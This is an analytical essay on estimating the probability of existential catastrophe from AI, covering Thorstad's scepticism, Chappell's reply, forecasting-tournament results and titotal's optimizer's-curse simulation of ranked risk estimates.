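Suppose ten alarms come from a single source, which is equally likely to be good or poor. A good source's alarms prove serious 30 percent of the time, and a poor source's 2 percent of the time. At first, the chance that a given alarm is serious is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 16 percent. Nine alarms then turn out not to be serious. The chance of this is about 4 percent if the source is good (0.7 to the ninth power) and about 83 percent if it is poor (0.98 to the ninth power). The chance that the source is good therefore falls from 50 percent to about 4.6 percent, and the chance that the tenth alarm is serious falls to about 3.3 percent.

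Failed warnings about other dangers can lower the estimate for AI a lot, but only if the warning about AI comes from the same source or rests on the same kind of reasoning. Otherwise, the nine failures are irrelevant and the estimate stays at 16 percent.

Thorstad's best evidence of a common source is the history of fears about nanotechnology. In his telling, Yudkowsky and others in his circle followed the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and became very afraid of self-replicating nanobots. Yudkowsky decided that only superhuman AI could stop them, and founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) to build it. He now warns that building it would kill everyone. Thorstad sees this as a series of confident predictions of doom that keep changing and don't come true.

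This does count against Yudkowsky's judgement, but it is harder to hold it against everyone who worries about AI. The overpopulation scare didn't start with effective altruists. Ord put the risk at only 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, so showing that these dangers are unlikely to end humanity doesn't refute him. Longtermists and effective altruists also did much of the work of lowering those estimates, and investigating and withdrawing one's own warnings is more typical of a good source than a poor one.

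Pierson replied differently, arguing that some of the warnings were right, since effective altruists worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI long before most people did. Earlier in the interview, Thorstad had praised them for being among the few who warned about pandemics. But he said their record must be judged by what they predicted, which was *existentially catastrophic* pandemics and AI.

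The result depends heavily on how past alarms are scored. If one of the nine alarms in the example had proved serious, the chance for the tenth would be back at about 16 percent. Thorstad is right that COVID-19 can't count as a success for a prediction of extinction. Counting it as a success for the looser prediction that pandemics would do great harm supports only the conclusion that AI may do great harm too. Thorstad already believes that, and told the hosts he was frightened of autonomous weapons and deepfakes. But his stricter scoring can never record a success, because nobody would be left after human extinction to record it. It would be fairer to score each alarm by whether later study made the danger look more or less real. Later study has mostly made climate change and nuclear war look less likely to cause extinction, but it hasn't clearly pointed either way for engineered pandemics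 and AI.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

There is also a limit to how far a good argument can push an estimate down. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the theory might be wrong, the model might be badly built, or someone might have slipped in the arithmetic. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculation is suspect. They used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. The full probability has two parts:

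P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the debate about the dangers of frontier physics, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in a million chance of disaster. The risk is then about 1 in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

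A very low estimate of AI risk is hard to defend without near-certainty in the arguments for it. Suppose Thorstad's objections to Carlsmith, if sound, leave the risk at 1 in a million. If he is 95 percent sure they are sound, and would otherwise accept Carlsmith's estimate of 10 percent, he should put the risk at about 0.5 percent. To stay near 1 in a million, he would have to be about 99.999 percent sure.

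However, model uncertainty affects high estimates too. If Carlsmith thinks there is an even chance that his argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 without it, his 10 percent estimate should fall to about 5 percent. Model uncertainty also affects estimates for well-studied dangers. If Halstead's climate models have a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, his estimate of about 1 in 100,000 for direct risk becomes about eleven times larger. In each example the answer depends on the person's prior, meaning what they would believe if the analysis were no help at all.

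Ranking unreliable estimates also introduces a bias called the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies this idea to these same dangers.

### A 1 percent chance of very high stakes

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) took the point about flawed arguments further. If you are 99 percent confident in a model on which a project is worth 1 unit of value, and 1 percent confident in a model on which it is worth a million, the first model contributes 0.99 to the expected value and the second contributes 10,000, so it hardly matters how good the first model is. Chappell argued that to show the stakes are low, you have to show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely or that some equally credible scenario cancels it out.

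Chappell was answering Thorstad's work on the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Longtermists need something like this hypothesis, because if the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe only protects humanity until the next. Thorstad had called the hypothesis "probably false". Chappell considers this far too weak an objection, since even a 1 percent credence in the hypothesis would keep the expected stakes very high.

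Thorstad replied in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post in which he named this move the nontrivial probability gambit. He says that the disputed claims, which include a significant near-term risk from AI, are implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for them. A defender using the gambit assigns such a claim a probability like 1 percent, without answering either complaint, and argues that the stakes are large enough for even that probability to matter. Thorstad objects that anyone could do this for any claim, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is less silly, but the versions that produce huge values combine the strong claims that risk is 10 to 20 percent this century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or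 more within a few centuries, and that safety will then last for a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to start that combination at 1 percent.

He also thinks longtermists use the gambit too often. If an argument depends on a dozen separate claims and each gets a probability of 1 percent, the product is 10⁻²⁴. That more than cancels the factor of 10²⁰ between the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today and the 10³⁰ who might live in the future.

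Chappell replied in the comments on *Epistemics (Part 10)* that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and his 1 percent was only an illustration. This seems right, because a footnote to *Rule high stakes in, not out* had allowed people to give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one. But it also means his argument can't persuade people who sincerely give the claim such a low credence.

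Chappell's more important answer was that Thorstad's negligible credences are the extreme ones. He could not imagine being so sure, for example, that humans won't settle other star systems in the next two thousand years. He accused Thorstad of "stacking the deck" by treating his own priors as the default and demanding extensive argument from everyone else. Thorstad responded that he leaves his probabilities out of his papers because he hasn't given adequate grounds for them, and that academic readers can judge for themselves how badly the arguments fare.

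Thorstad's case for a low default rests partly on the claim that there are countless incompatible stories about the far future, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. But the number of stories depends on how finely people divide them up, a problem very close to the one he raised with Dreamland against the power-seeking theorem. David Mathers, another commenter, noted that there are far more ways for risk to be high and then fall than for everyone to end up listening to carols. People also want to survive, so they might work to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is working to get everyone listening to carols.

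A reader of *Rule high stakes in, not out* argued that Chappell's side is just as overconfident, because a very long future seems to require near-certainty of surviving each distant century. The reader later withdrew this argument. The expected length of the future grows without limit even if the risk per century falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived, and the risk this implies for the thousandth century, about 1 in 1,000, is not absurdly confident.

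Much of this argument about astronomical value can be set aside for AI. Thorstad has said that a 1 percent chance of extinction this century should frighten anyone, and it would be frightening even without counting 10³⁰ future people. But he disputes that the risk is anywhere near 1 percent.

### Where the priors come from

Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary. He said he just means that it is implausible, and that if someone asks why, "we're mostly back to priors". He has some grounds for his low prior, since many species last for millions of years, which would be nearly impossible if they faced anything like Ord's 1 in 6 risk every century. At that rate, a species would have less than an even chance of lasting four centuries.

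That comparison is reasonable if humans facing AI are like other mammals in an ordinary century. One commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* preferred a different comparison, writing that if people are about to build something more powerful than themselves, starting from 50 percent "might not be unreasonable". Garfinkel had noticed that some worried people seem to start about there, since they ask how the world would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone. He starts with a low estimate and needs arguments to raise it. He also admitted that it is unclear how to choose a prior in this case, or even exactly what a prior is.

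The disagreement may not be only about priors. Pierson said that predicting Moon landings or the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd in 1750, and she compared looking for truths that sound absurd to searching a haystack for needles. Thorstad replied that what matters is how reliably people recognise a needle and how often they mistake hay for one. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* similarly read him as doubting that certain kinds of abstract argument provide any evidence.

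That doubt could leave two people disagreeing even if they started with the same estimate. Suppose both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 percent, then read the same argument for it. One thinks such an argument is ten times more likely to look convincing if the danger is real, and moves to about 9 percent. The other thinks clever people can make this sort of argument look convincing whether or not it is true, and stays at 1 percent. To find out who is right, they would need to know how often similar arguments have held up in the past, which would lead them back to the dispute over nanotechnology and COVID-19.

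## What surveys and a simulation show about risk estimates

Pierson and Gibert also asked Thorstad how he could hold such a low prior when so many people disagree with it. In surveys, ordinary Americans and Chinese people put existential risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7, and skilled forecasters and specialists also put it far above 1 in 10,000. Thorstad replied "more or less" when asked whether all these people were wrong.

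Thorstad is reluctant to give a number. He had said on another podcast that, if he had to, he would go a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's total of 1 in 6, which Pierson and Gibert took to mean about 1 in 600. That is far below specialists' estimates, but the median superforecaster's estimate, 1 in 100 for extinction alone, is only about six times higher.

### The 2022 tournament and newer surveys

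The superforecasters' figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Thorstad had cited the same tournament on pandemics. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The table gives the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and those from a separate survey of 912 college graduates.

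| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100 from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | 5% | 2% |

Superforecasters and experts both rated AI a greater risk than nuclear war, which fits the pattern Thorstad describes. But superforecasters rated extinction from nuclear war about seven times more likely than extinction from engineered pathogens (0.074 against 0.01 percent), while Ord rates existential risk from engineered pandemics 33 times higher than from nuclear war. So people with good forecasting records don't always give the higher estimate to the danger that is harder to study.

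In a follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and months of argument changed few of their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent.

Estimates also depend on who takes part. A commenter on the tournament noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. This selection effect can be much larger at public events. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of a Harvard audience put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment between 40 and 60 percent before the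 event.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its answers from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. These questions don't cover extinction, so the answers can't replace the tournament's 3 percent estimate, which does.

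The surveys and the simulation show that risk estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves, which people can observe. Forecasters have also come to rate AI as more important. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

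### Noise, averages and bias

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert to look at the individual answers behind the averages, which are "all over the place". He would expect this spread if the answers contained a lot of bias and random noise and very little information. He added that when the true risk is tiny, large estimates have the most influence on the average.

Suppose nine forecasters put a risk at one in a million and a tenth puts it at 10 percent. The mean is about 1 percent, ten thousand times the estimate nine of them gave. The median is still one in a million. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten answers together and takes the tenth root, is about three in a million. The mean also exceeds the median in real surveys, though by less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean probability of 16.2 percent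 and a median of 5 percent for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

But the tournament figures are medians, and one very worried person has little effect on a median. At least half of those AI researchers must have answered 5 percent or more. Averaging can't explain that, though a bias that most of them share could.

There is good evidence for one such bias among the public. The college graduates' median for extinction was 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds, their median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member wrote under the institute's announcement that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but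 even a much smaller effect could change their estimates a lot.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. That would be close to Thorstad's critique. But someone who expects the danger to come only from much more capable systems would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and an alarming one for 2100.

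### Can a track record help?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts. But there is no comparable record or reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to use their own judgement.

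A forecaster's past successes are a poor guide to how well they judge very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

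Narayanan and Kapoor would still trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, if they had to choose. The results so far give little support for that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, while the experts had given 8.6 percent.

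Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. This supports Thorstad's doubt that skill at forecasting the next year or two carries over to predicting the end of humanity. However, the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so forecasts that vary widely can contain useful information when forecasters have some evidence to work from.

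Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also makes it hard to defend a confident low estimate. One reader objected that if the forecasts are this unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, but that is a view about how governments should act and doesn't make the risk smaller. A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress and can be used alongside scenario planning. Thorstad prefers scenarios and similar methods when uncertainty is this wide, because precise numbers can mislead.

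### The optimizer's curse

When uncertain risk estimates are ranked, the largest can be too high even if nobody is biased towards any particular danger. The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, an article that Thorstad looked over. In the example, threat A has a 0.25 percent chance of causing extinction and threat B has a 1 percent chance. An evaluator estimates B at 1.1 percent, which is nearly right, and A at 2 percent, which is eight times too high. This mistake puts A at the top of the list. If the estimate for A had been eight times too low, A would have stayed at the bottom and attracted little attention.

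The optimizer's curse is the tendency for the top item in a ranking to be overestimated, even when errors are equally likely in both directions. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the person who overvalued the item most, so careful bidders offer less than they think the item is worth.

In June 2026, titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 100 threats. Their true risks follow a power law with exponent 2, and none is below 1 in 10 million, so the chance that a threat's true risk is greater than x is:

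P(true risk > x) = 10⁻⁷ / x

This means that threats above 1 in 100,000 are ten times rarer than threats above 1 in a million. The evaluator's estimate of each threat is:

estimate = true risk × 10ᵉ

The error e follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so about 68 percent of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The model caps estimates at 100 percent.

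Across several thousand runs of the simulation, the median overestimate of the top-ranked threat was a factor of about 60,000. That threat typically had an estimated risk of 1 in 100 and a true risk of about 1 in a million.

The result changes a lot with the settings. The top threat is overestimated by a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats and about a million with 1,000 threats. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplies the overestimate by roughly 100. Making the power law steeper has little effect, but making it flatter reduces the overestimate because the largest true risks stand out more. Even an evaluator who underestimates threats by a factor of 1,000 on average still overestimates the top one by a factor of about ten. titotal could make the overestimate disappear only by combining several favourable settings.

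Another version of the simulation bears more directly on Thorstad's phrase. Half of the 100 threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude in their risk estimates, and half were "speculative", with errors of two. Both groups' true risks followed the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times more dangerous than the top grounded one but was actually about four times less dangerous. Ord puts the risk from AI 100 times higher than the risk from nuclear war, so error alone could produce a ranking much like his.

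The commenter MaxReith noted that, in the basic version, someone who wants to work on the largest risk should still choose the top-ranked threat. All the estimates are equally unreliable, so the evaluator has no better guide. But when some estimates are more reliable than others, the best choice may be a threat with a lower but better-grounded estimate.

### What drives the factor of 60,000

Most of the result follows from the size of the assumed errors. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Here one standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The simulated figure is slightly lower because the risk with the highest estimate sometimes ranks first partly due to a higher true risk.

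The spread of answers in the tournament gives a rough check on that assumption. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of AI experts put AI extinction risk between 0.25 and 12 percent. If their answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 orders of magnitude. By titotal's rule of thumb, this would reduce the overestimate to a factor of around 2,000. However, disagreement is only a rough guide to error, because experts who all make the same mistake will agree with one another.

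The model also assumes that nearly all true risks are tiny. Under its power law, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1 percent is only about 1 in 1,000. A commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model rules out serious threats almost by assumption, and this seems right to me. If AI's true risk were 1 percent, nobody could overestimate it by more than a factor of 100, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, wars and many other dangers roughly follow one, but admitted that this was the assumption most likely to be wrong. Those power laws describe large and small events of one kind, such as earthquakes, while the model applies a power law across different kinds of danger.

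Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought the model made the errors too large and the differences between true risks too small. titotal then tried a flatter power law, with an exponent of 1.5, and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overestimate was still more than 100. This makes the curse hard to dismiss, but it also shows that the figure of 60,000 depends too much on the model's assumptions to be relied on heavily.

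The model's errors are independent, so overestimating one threat doesn't make overestimating another more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Part of this could be a general pessimism that raises all of a person's estimates. Such an error doesn't move one threat above another, so it doesn't add to the optimizer's curse. If only one order of magnitude of independent error were left, the overestimate would fall from 60,000 to about 600 under titotal's rule. titotal left correlations out of the model, but expected that including them would probably weaken the curse.

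Finally, the simulated evaluator takes every estimate at face value. Someone who knew how the model worked would shrink each estimate towards the prior, which here is the power law. From an estimate of 1 percent, they should conclude that the true risk is probably below one in a million. An evaluator who did this correctly would avoid the curse.

titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks make an explicit correction like this. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because it relied heavily on a single trial. But Ord's figures are credences, which should already take his prior into account. He may have lowered his first guess about AI before writing down 1 in 10, and nobody can tell from the number whether he lowered it enough.

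Deciding how much to shrink an estimate requires a prior. Jim Buhler pointed out in the comments that someone assessing a new health programme can look at many similar programmes and expect the new one to be fairly ordinary. What counts as an ordinary existential risk is much less clear. If the prior allows some risks of 10 percent, the correction for AI could be small, but under titotal's power law it is enormous.

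The model also ranks a different risk first in most runs, while real groups keep naming AI, pandemics and nuclear war. titotal attributes this consistency to an early overestimate of AI risk that spread from Yudkowsky's circle through effective altruism to everyone else. Jack_S answered that people from different backgrounds, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, became worried because they found the arguments convincing. The simulation can't settle this disagreement because it includes neither the spread of ideas nor any evidence about AI. It shows that random error could put a poorly understood danger at the top of a list, but a danger could also be there because it really is the largest.

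titotal suggested a partial test, which is to have a research group rank risks in some area where the true probabilities are known and see whether it overestimates the top one as much as the model predicts. Such a test could show how large people's errors usually are and whether they correct for them, although it still wouldn't reveal the true risk from AI.
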